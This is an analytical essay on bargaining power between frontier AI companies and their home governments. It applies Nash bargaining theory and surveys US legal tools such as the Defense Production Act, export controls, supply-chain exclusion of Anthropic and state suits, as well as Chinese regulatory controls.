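# Bargaining power between frontier AI companies and their home governments

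## The two sides, what each wants, and what gives one of them leverage

A frontier AI firm trains artificial intelligence models at or near the best capability yet reached; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Its home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters and does its main work. Governments want what the models can do for their economies and armed forces, and the firms need legal permission, markets and protection, which a state can supply or refuse. Bargaining power is a side's ability to get better terms because refusing a deal would hurt it less than it would hurt the other side. Economists, political scientists and people in the industry disagree widely about which side has more.

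Only a few companies build frontier AI models. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), two former Biden White House officials, named four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) as ahead on almost every measure of general capability, and judged that no Chinese firm could yet match the best of them. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, puts the number of private organisations able to produce state-of-the-art models at three or four. Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power*, uses a looser count and credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. He also puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent in May 2025, against 15 percent for China. Nearly all the firms therefore have either Washington or Beijing as their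 home government, and the two relationships differ. Segal sees little question that the Chinese Communist Party controls China's technology sector, but he finds no predictable balance between firms and the state in the United States.

### What each side needs from the other

A government's most obvious need is AI capability, and it produces little of this itself. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The comparison is rough because it leaves out defence research and counts all kinds of investment, but the gap is about thirty to one, and most corrections would still leave it large. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the war in Ukraine persuaded many military planners that success in war depends on a country's commercial technology companies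 as well as its arms industry.

Governments also want growth, jobs and tax revenue from the firms, and they want foreign customers to buy from these firms rather than from a rival power's. In November 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to name more than two dozen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions", meaning domestic companies that a government favours because it considers them vital. The aim was to win foreign buyers from Chinese suppliers, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. Firms on the list could receive faster export licences, help with their operations abroad and access to federal financing.

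The firms have a longer list of wants. They need legal permission to train, release and sell their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The firms also need governments to open markets. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had agreed to let tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips go to Qatar ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI). The same department can also close markets. In November, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a new rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms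 embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

Buchanan and Collins add electricity, foreign researchers and defence against spies. They cite an Anthropic estimate that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and they expect firms to look to the Gulf if they cannot get that power at home. They also cite a Georgetown University study in which 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, so visa policy directly affects what the firms can build. Spies want a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it, and no company can match a state's means of detecting foreign intelligence services. Buchanan advises Anthropic, and the essay argues for closer partnership, so the list comes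 from an advocate. Still, few people dispute that the companies have these needs, though they disagree about how much a government can demand in return for meeting them.

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list the ways states and technology companies can strengthen each other and the ways they can weaken each other, and they object to the common picture of a plain contest between the two. Several items appear on both lists. A state that can give a firm priority for chips and electricity can also cut it off, and a firm whose investment creates jobs can threaten to take that investment elsewhere. As in ordinary bargaining, both sides gain by cooperating but disagree about the terms, which here include who may use a model, for what purposes and under whose supervision. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the result as a contest between governments and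 private developers over who sets those rules, alongside the older contest between states.

### How fallbacks divide the gains

A side's fallback is what it would have if there were no deal. A firm's fallback might be its sales to private customers without any government contract, and a government's might be a weaker model from another supplier. The mathematician John Nash gave the standard method for deriving a deal's terms from the fallbacks in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He showed that only one division meets four conditions for a reasonable settlement: it wastes nothing, treats identical parties identically, does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and does not change when someone removes an option the parties would have passed over anyway.

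Write V for what the deal is worth to the two sides together, f for the firm's fallback and g for the government's. Nash's division makes the product of the two gains, (firm's share − f) × (government's share − g), as large as possible. If the two shares simply add up to V, the product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds:

firm's share = f + (V − f − g) / 2 = (V + f − g) / 2

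Suppose a deal is worth 100, the firm's fallback is 30 and the government's is 20. The deal adds 50, which they split equally, so the firm ends with 55 and the government with 45. Now the government threatens to bar the firm from all public contracts if the talks fail. The ban would cut the firm's fallback to 10. It would also cut the government's to 15, because its offices would lose the firm's products. The deal now adds 75, and an equal split of that leaves the firm with 47.5 and the government with 52.5, even though the government hasn't carried out its threat.

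| | Firm's fallback | Government's fallback | What the deal adds | Firm gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Threat that costs the firm 20 and the government 5 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Threat that costs each side 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| Threat that costs the firm 5 and the government 15 | 25 | 5 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

Only the difference between the two sides' fallbacks affects the split. A threat that would hurt its target more than its issuer shifts the split in the issuer's favor by half the difference in harm. A threat that would hurt both equally gains nothing, however severe it is, and one that would hurt the issuer more leaves the issuer worse off than making no threat.

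All this assumes that the target believes the threat, which it has good reason to doubt. If the firm refuses to budge, the government can carry out the ban and fall to 15, or give way and take 45 on the old terms. Nash's later paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), assumes that each side chooses its threat before bargaining and cannot withdraw it, but real governments can withdraw theirs. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that this problem shrinks considerably when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, as a firm and its home government do. A government may then punish at a loss so that its later threats are believed. Segal reads the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can bar a supplier from government work, as partly an attempt to intimidate other American technology companies.

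Fallbacks also come in two kinds. The economist Abhinay Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that they affect the terms of a deal differently. An outside option is one that a party can take only by ending the talks for good, such as a rival offer for a house. If a buyer and a seller would otherwise settle on £60,000, a rival offer of £59,000 does nothing for the seller, because everyone knows she would not take it, but a rival offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000. An inside option is what a party has while the disagreement lasts, such as the use of the house until the sale. The larger it is, the better that party's terms, as long as neither party has a good reason to walk away.

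A firm in dispute with its home government usually stays under that government's laws and keeps selling to private customers, so the 30 and the 20 are best understood as what each side has while the dispute lasts. Moving abroad is an outside option, and by Muthoo's reasoning, a threat to move gains the firm nothing unless moving would be worth more to it than the 55 it gets at home.

Muthoo's other main point is that the side better able to wait gets more, which is why unions build up strike funds and employers stockpile goods before a pay dispute. A frontier firm that loses ground to rivals with every month of delay is probably in more of a hurry than a ministry, though in a war the ministry could easily be the one in more of a hurry.

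### Where real bargaining departs from the model

In Nash's bargaining model, both parties keep the agreement they reach. A state cannot easily bind itself this way, because a legislature that grants a tax break can later repeal it. A firm that relies on such a promise to build a data centre may face worse terms once it is built. The firm's own promises can be just as easy to break when they are voluntary.

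Officials within a government can also disagree. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restriction. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that a House committee had, the day before, published details of the Commerce Department's approval of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, some of which the Pentagon connects with the Chinese military. Nvidia and AMD make chips, not frontier models, but AI firms deal with the same divided officials. A company that loses in one department can try another, and a threat from one department loses force if another might lift it.

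Officials answer to voters, who can replace them. In October 2026, a month before the congressional elections, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. A firm that has made concessions to keep peace with one administration may have to make them again to the next. Voters can also strengthen a government's bargaining position. Muthoo points out that a government is hard to move once it has made a public demand that it cannot drop without serious political damage at home, so the other side is more likely to give way. If the other side has also made it hard for itself to back down, the result may be a stalemate.

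The model has two parties, but a government faces several firms. It can take a contract from one and offer it to another, which improves its position if talks with any one firm fail. But rival firms sometimes want the same thing. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules on advanced AI on 30 November 2026.

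Finally, Nash's model assumes that both parties know what the deal is worth, but Segal notes that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Muthoo shows how such a gap causes damaging disputes. A union that cannot see a firm's revenue may have to strike to find out whether the firm could pay more, and access to the accounts might prevent the strike. Letting the government test models before release could serve a similar purpose. Buchanan and Collins report that some companies have agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, early access to their models.

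### Five views of where the power lies

Opinion on who has the upper hand falls into five broad positions.

1. The government has the last word. It makes the law and commands force, so a firm keeps only the freedom that the state chooses to leave it.
2. Firms have power because governments depend on their investment. Officials who need growth and jobs avoid frightening investors, even when no firm lobbies or threatens; political scientists call this structural power.
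3. Firms have leverage until they build, and lose it afterwards. Nobody can move a finished data centre, so the state can then demand better terms, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain.
4. An indispensable firm and its government bind each other. Each would suffer so badly from a break that neither can press the other very far, as with the chipmakers TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.
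5. A decisive lead would end the bargaining. A firm whose AI was far enough ahead to overpower rivals or a state would no longer need to make deals, unless the state took control of it first.

The people who hold these positions disagree on four questions of fact, each about a quantity in Nash's formula. One is whether a firm can move abroad, which determines how good its alternative to a deal at home is. If it cannot, the case for structural power has to rest on investment that firms might withhold at home. Another is who controls the chips, electricity and researchers. The answer determines how much a government could worsen the firm's alternative, and whether a third party, such as a foreign chipmaker or another state, also has some control over them.

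Whether punishment works depends on how much it harms the government that inflicts it, and on whether courts and other departments let it stand. If one firm proves easy to replace or take over, the government has a good alternative to reaching a deal, and claims that firms are indispensable are exaggerated.

The case for a decisive lead also assumes that the leader's advantage grows with time. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this with the argument that American frontier firms can use their own models to improve the next ones, spend their revenue on more computing power and keep competitors from doing the same. Leicht is concerned with countries that have no frontier firm, so the argument alone doesn't show that a frontier firm could outgrow its own government, which can still reach its offices, data centres and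 staff.

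## The view that the government has the last word: its legal powers in the United States

The view that the government has the last word rests on its one-sided power over companies. A company is created by law. Legislatures decide that a corporation can own property, that its shareholders are not liable for its debts and that courts will enforce its contracts, and they can change any of these rules. The state can also tax a company, forbid its products, order it to produce, prosecute its managers and take its property, using police and soldiers if necessary.

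### Why a state should prevail

This argument predates the current disputes over AI. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, suggested that the internet could end the system of sovereign states, in place since 1648. Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, replied in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that states were the better bet. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints the main part of his reply, which notes that companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them. It adds that people turn to the government in a disaster, not to the chief executive of Apple, and that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, lost its supply of chips because a government decided to block the sales. The Week's *Is big tech its own country?* also points out that governments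 can break up technology companies.

In Walt's Huawei example, the United States cut the company off, and China, Huawei's home government, could not stop it. The case shows how much a state can do to a company, but also that a home government's protection has limits. Bremmer later moved away from describing a contest between governments and technology companies. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question* introduces his follow-up essay, whose subtitle refers to a "fusion" of technology companies' power with the state's.

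Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, applied the argument to AI in March 2026 in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by barring its products. Thompson starts from international law, which he calls fake because nobody can enforce it, so the strong decide. He argues that nuclear weapons change who is strong, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, a company that decides for itself how its models are used is building a rival to the American military, and no government will tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic must leave such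 decisions to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson separately accepts the moral argument that elected officials, rather than an unelected executive, should control the military. Amodei responds that the law lags behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life. Thompson agrees that this is a danger, but wants Congress to deal with it.

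Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has defended Anthropic, calls Thompson's argument the most influential version of the charge that the company was naive to resist. The argument has two weak points. First, Thompson concedes that current models are obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the military, so the choice he describes between submission and destruction lies in the future. Second, his analogy with international law is weak because courts in the United States enforce the law, even against presidents. Thompson observes that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, exceeded his legal authority when he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. If the government always won, it could have ignored that limit. How much final authority an official has depends on the statutes.

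### Orders and information under the Defense Production Act

American officials have about nine legal powers that could bind an AI firm. These powers differ most in speed, and several have never been applied to a frontier AI firm.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How soon it binds | Use on frontier AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders: Defense Production Act, Title I | The President, through the Pentagon and other departments | 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
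| Information demands: Defense Production Act, section 705 | The President, through the Commerce Department | Weeks | Yes, under President Biden |
| Export controls: Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | At once, by letter | Yes, June 2026 |
| Exclusion from national security systems: 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of War and the heads of the armed services | Days | Yes, Anthropic, March 2026 |
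| Exclusion from an agency's supply chain: Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of any executive agency | 30 days to object, or at once if urgent | Yes, Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers: International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President | At once | Untested |
| Antitrust: Sherman and Clayton Acts | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, states | Years | Yes, Google, over its search engine |
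| Federal consumer law: Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Months or years | Investigations |
| State suits | State attorneys general | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a judgment | Yes, Florida against OpenAI |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I lets the President make a company fill government orders before all others, and the Pentagon gives these priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year, nearly all of them routine. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier firm, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. The Act shields the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it had to delay.

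The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it is less clear that the government can use the Act to change what a company sells. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without them, and the Pentagon could have replied that the model was the same and only the contract differed. No court has settled which of them would be right, and the answer might depend on whether engineers had to retrain the model or the company only had to remove a clause from the contract. Amodei also called the threat inconsistent with the Pentagon's threat to label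 the company a supply chain risk, since one treats Claude as essential to national security and the other treats Anthropic as a danger to it. A government can need a product and still distrust its maker, but its lawyers would have to persuade judges of both.

The Act also excludes employment contracts, so although the President can use it to put the Pentagon first among a lab's customers, he cannot use it to make a researcher stay. This is a serious gap because only a small number of people know how to build the next model.

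Section 705 of the same Act lets officials demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas to find out what the country's industry can do. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including their safety test results and how they protected the weights. His administration announced in January 2024 that it was collecting such reports. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no court ruled on whether section 705 authorizes such a requirement. The power matters for bargaining because compulsory reports are the quickest way for officials to learn what the labs know about their models.

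Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done more than fifty times. The 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any later order depends on a further extension. Republicans lost both houses in the November 2026 elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), so a Democratic majority could demand limits on how the President uses the Act against AI firms in exchange for the next extension.

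### Export controls

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with military uses. Its regulations allow it to add a control without writing a general rule, by notifying a single company by letter that a particular sale now needs a licence. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 for its best AI chips, and again in April 2025 for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments it could no longer use. A company that defies such a letter faces fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and, if the violation is wilful, those responsible face up to 20 years in prison. In June 2026 the administration used export control law against a frontier AI company directly, in its order on Anthropic's newest models.

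The deemed export rule may be the most intrusive part of US export controls for AI firms. Under the rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in San Francisco. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but it covers many of the foreign researchers the labs rely on. If the Commerce Department controlled the export of a lab's training methods, the lab might need a licence before some of its own staff could keep reading its code.

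Published technology is exempt, so the rule doesn't cover model weights that a firm has released for anyone to download. Commerce has also been hesitant to control weights themselves. In January 2025 it issued a control on the weights of the largest unreleased models, but in May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the whole rule that contained it.

Courts have little power to review export control decisions because Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which judges ordinarily strike down arbitrary decisions by officials. A company can still argue that Commerce had no statutory power at all or that it violated the Constitution. Free speech is the most likely constitutional ground, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is a form of expression. The Supreme Court has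 never ruled on whether the numbers in a trained model also count as expression. Export control is probably the best tool on the list for an official who wants quick results and few hearings.

### Exclusion from government work

Two statutes let officials bar a supplier from government work because of supply chain risk, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, military leaders can exclude a company from contracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons. They must first obtain a risk assessment, find that no milder measure would work and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives every executive agency a similar power. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to object, but can act without waiting in an urgent case. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment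 calls the 2018 power "rarely used" and notes that the Pentagon could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement instead.

The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the newer one, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under the older statute. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's justification "slim". In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the newer statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the appeals judges did not dispute that the older statute requires a bad motive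 or that Anthropic had none. They held that the newer statute does not require one, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. They also resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. One judge dissented on the motive question.

On the majority's reading, a company that refuses a contract term can lose its subcontracts as well as the contract, even if its reasons are honest. That makes refusal much more expensive than in ordinary purchasing, where a buyer who dislikes the terms goes elsewhere. The power covers only the agency's own purchases, so a cloud company can sell Claude to private customers while keeping it out of what it supplies to the Pentagon. Steptoe reports that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe also reports that the Pentagon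 may have exceeded its authority by telling contractors to keep Anthropic's products off certain systems even outside government work.

The September ruling may not stand. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the administration asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

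### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the President wide control over transactions once he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. He can block payments, freeze property and forbid dealings the same day. Violations carry the same penalties as export offences. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades.

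The main limit is that the property or transaction must involve a foreign interest. This would exclude an AI firm owned and staffed by Americans and selling only to Americans, but no frontier firm fits that description. They sell worldwide, and state investment funds from the Gulf hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A President could argue that those shares are a sufficient foreign interest, but the argument would be a stretch, and nobody has tried it on an American AI company.

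Recent cases suggest that judges would resist. Congress excluded the exchange of information and informational materials from the Act, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exclusion to block Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers look much like informational material. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. A majority would not read broad emergency language as granting powers that Congress had not clearly given.

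### Antitrust, consumer law and the states

Antitrust law offers the most drastic remedy on the list, a court-ordered break-up, but takes the longest to produce one. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling that Google was an illegal monopolist in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because generative AI had brought new competition. He did forbid exclusive distribution deals, including for Google's Gemini AI app, but five years of litigation had only a marginal effect on Google's frontier AI. A slow case can still burden a company, and an administration can offer to settle it.

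The Federal Trade Commission can move sooner when it only wants information. In January 2024 it gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to answer questions about their investments in each other. It also enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but its settlements can be severe in other ways. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. A frontier lab subject to the same remedy would lose its model, though the Commission has never attempted anything on that scale.

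State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without the President's permission. Some also supervise charities and companies registered in their state. OpenAI began as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California, so in 2025 it could restructure only after the attorneys general of both states agreed not to object. Delaware's conditions included a safety committee with authority to halt the release of a model. This is a direct example of the legal-creation argument, since the officials used corporate law to shape how a frontier firm governs itself.

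In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, the order would require OpenAI to stop developing new models until an outside party had approved its safety measures. OpenAI would also have to bar minors, stop advertising ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable", stop giving it human-like traits and stop it from offering more after answering a question. If OpenAI did not comply, it could release no new models in Florida, though the existing ones could stay. Uthmeier's legal theories are ordinary: gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance. His evidence includes cases in which ChatGPT allegedly helped users harm themselves or plan killings. Labs that warn the public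 about their technology also give officials material to use against them, and Uthmeier cites OpenAI's own warnings about existential risk. Thompson turned Amodei's nuclear comparison against Anthropic in much the same way.

In early October the motion was before Judge Heather Beato of Florida's Tenth Judicial Circuit. OpenAI could argue, among other things, that Florida has no authority to regulate research done in California, or that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. Courts have not yet clearly accepted the speech argument. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, and she let the family pursue product liability claims. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but Uthmeier's claims are harder to attack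 because they rest on general law that long predates AI.

Blaze Media complains that the motion doesn't cover Claude, Gemini or Grok. Leaving them out is odd if the aim is to protect children, but it makes the motion a stronger threat. Floridians could switch to a rival chatbot, so the state would lose little by carrying out the threat, while OpenAI would lose new business from a state of some 23 million people. An order against every AI company at once would harm Florida far more.

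### Limits in the Constitution and the courts

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the leading case on the limits of a President's power over companies. In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and a strike about to stop steel production, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman gave the mills back at once, and the strike went ahead.

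Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A President's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its expressed will. A priority order for a product that a lab already sells would have Congress's authorisation. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic went beyond what either exclusion statute allows. A decree taking over a lab to keep it running would resemble Truman's, unless the government could base it on an existing law. One candidate is a power from the 1948 draft law that lets a President take over a plant that refuses a valid order for the armed forces. Truman's lawyers chose not to rely on that law, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a company whose product is software.

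*Youngstown* limits the President far more than it limits the government as a whole. Congress could pass a law allowing him to seize AI labs, and the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay fair value for what it took. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection covers trade secrets, so a lab could probably claim compensation for its weights and training methods as well as its buildings. Compensation comes after the taking, often years later, and the requirement would not stop a government that was prepared to pay. But investors value the leading labs at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress would have to find the money.

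Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments gave it little help in the D.C. Circuit. The judges accepted that the company had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against it, but they attributed the Pentagon's action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its speech. They also thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion satisfied due process. The speech and the refusal are hard to separate in this dispute because both concerned the same two uses of Claude. Under the judges' reasoning, an official who wanted to punish a critic could propose a contract term the critic was sure to reject, then cite the refusal as the reason for acting.

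These rights are worth less when courts take longer to enforce them. In April 2026 three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered it, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces in part. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them calling the legal questions "novel and difficult" and accepting that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed that harm against the military's needs during a war, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records them describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Their final ruling came nearly seven months after the exclusion, whereas the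 steel companies, who also sued in wartime, had won in less than eight weeks. A firm that is right about the law can still lose a year of contracts before it wins in court, and officials who know this can gain a lot in negotiation even when their legal position is weak.

### Pressure with no statute behind it

The government sometimes puts pressure on technology companies without using a legal instrument. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. But the companies best placed to sue had just obtained the licences they wanted. Such agreements rarely reach a judge, because the companies with a legal complaint have also agreed to the bargain.

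Promises can serve the same purpose. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. It is voluntary, and Trump calls it "morally binding". Anthropic signed it the same month it lost to the administration in the D.C. Circuit. Breaking such a promise is not an offence, but officials who award licences and contracts could hold it against the company.

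President Trump has said that officials threatened an AI executive with jail. In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November 2026, he told the journalist Ross Douthat that officials had learned of somebody "doing something bad with AI", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. He said they phoned the person, said "Get ready to go to jail", and advised spending a last evening with the family before an arrest in the morning. According to Trump, the executive then "totally changed everything". When asked whether this person led a major AI company, Trump answered "One of the big ones", as NDTV Profit's *Trump Says An AI CEO Was Told To 'Get Ready'* reports.

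CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump* (2026) confirms the interview and its date, but Trump is the only source for the episode. International Business Times UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* notes that Trump gave no name, date or offence, and that the White House and the Justice Department had not immediately answered another outlet's questions. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because Douthat was asking about the public's fears of AI. Even so, he told the story as an example of how he handles AI companies, and other executives will have heard it.

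The threat would have had a weak legal basis. Police need probable cause to believe someone has committed a crime before arresting them, and Trump said he did not think the conduct was malicious. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten legal sanctions to suppress speech they dislike, though the executive's conduct may have had nothing to do with speech. To challenge the threat in court, the executive would have had to come forward and sue a government that also controls the company's export licences. If the story is true, one telephone call achieved overnight what takes weeks or years under the statutes. Trump did not claim unlimited power, however. He told Douthat that whatever President Xi says goes in China, while his own authority was "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong".

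## Government powers over home AI firms in China and Europe

Trump's comparison with Xi suggests that a government's power to overrule companies depends on the kind of state. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's legislature, regulators and courts, so a company has no independent body to appeal to if the leadership decides against it. The British and French governments need statutory authority for most of what they do to companies, and judges can overrule them. France also makes its AI law jointly with the other 26 members of the European Union.

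### China's control over launches, boards and data

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, services that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A technical standard from early 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". The procedure, which officials call a filing, works as a licence because a service cannot launch until the regulator accepts it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the state loses almost nothing by refusing one more chatbot. The rules don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use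 or offers only abroad.

The Chinese Communist Party also has people inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch wherever three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. In state-owned firms the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private firms the committee has no such formal right, and its influence depends on who its members are. The state has also bought small stakes with unusual rights in some private firms. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A director hears about plans early, so the Chinese state is less hampered than American regulators by a lack of information about the company.

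Security reviews give officials a harsher tool. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration opened a review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 Didi left the New York exchange and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). Its app returned to stores in January 2023. Under the Data Security Law the outcome of such a review is final, so no court can reverse it.

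Since 1 July 2026 the state has also supervised every stage of investing abroad, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the cabinet can review overseas investments and asset transfers, order investors to sell their shares, and fine those who disobey. The rules don't specify which deals would fail a review, so a company cannot know in advance whether its own would pass.

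### Export controls on Chinese models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. This gave China a veto over the sale. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 further entries, 23 of them in AI (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

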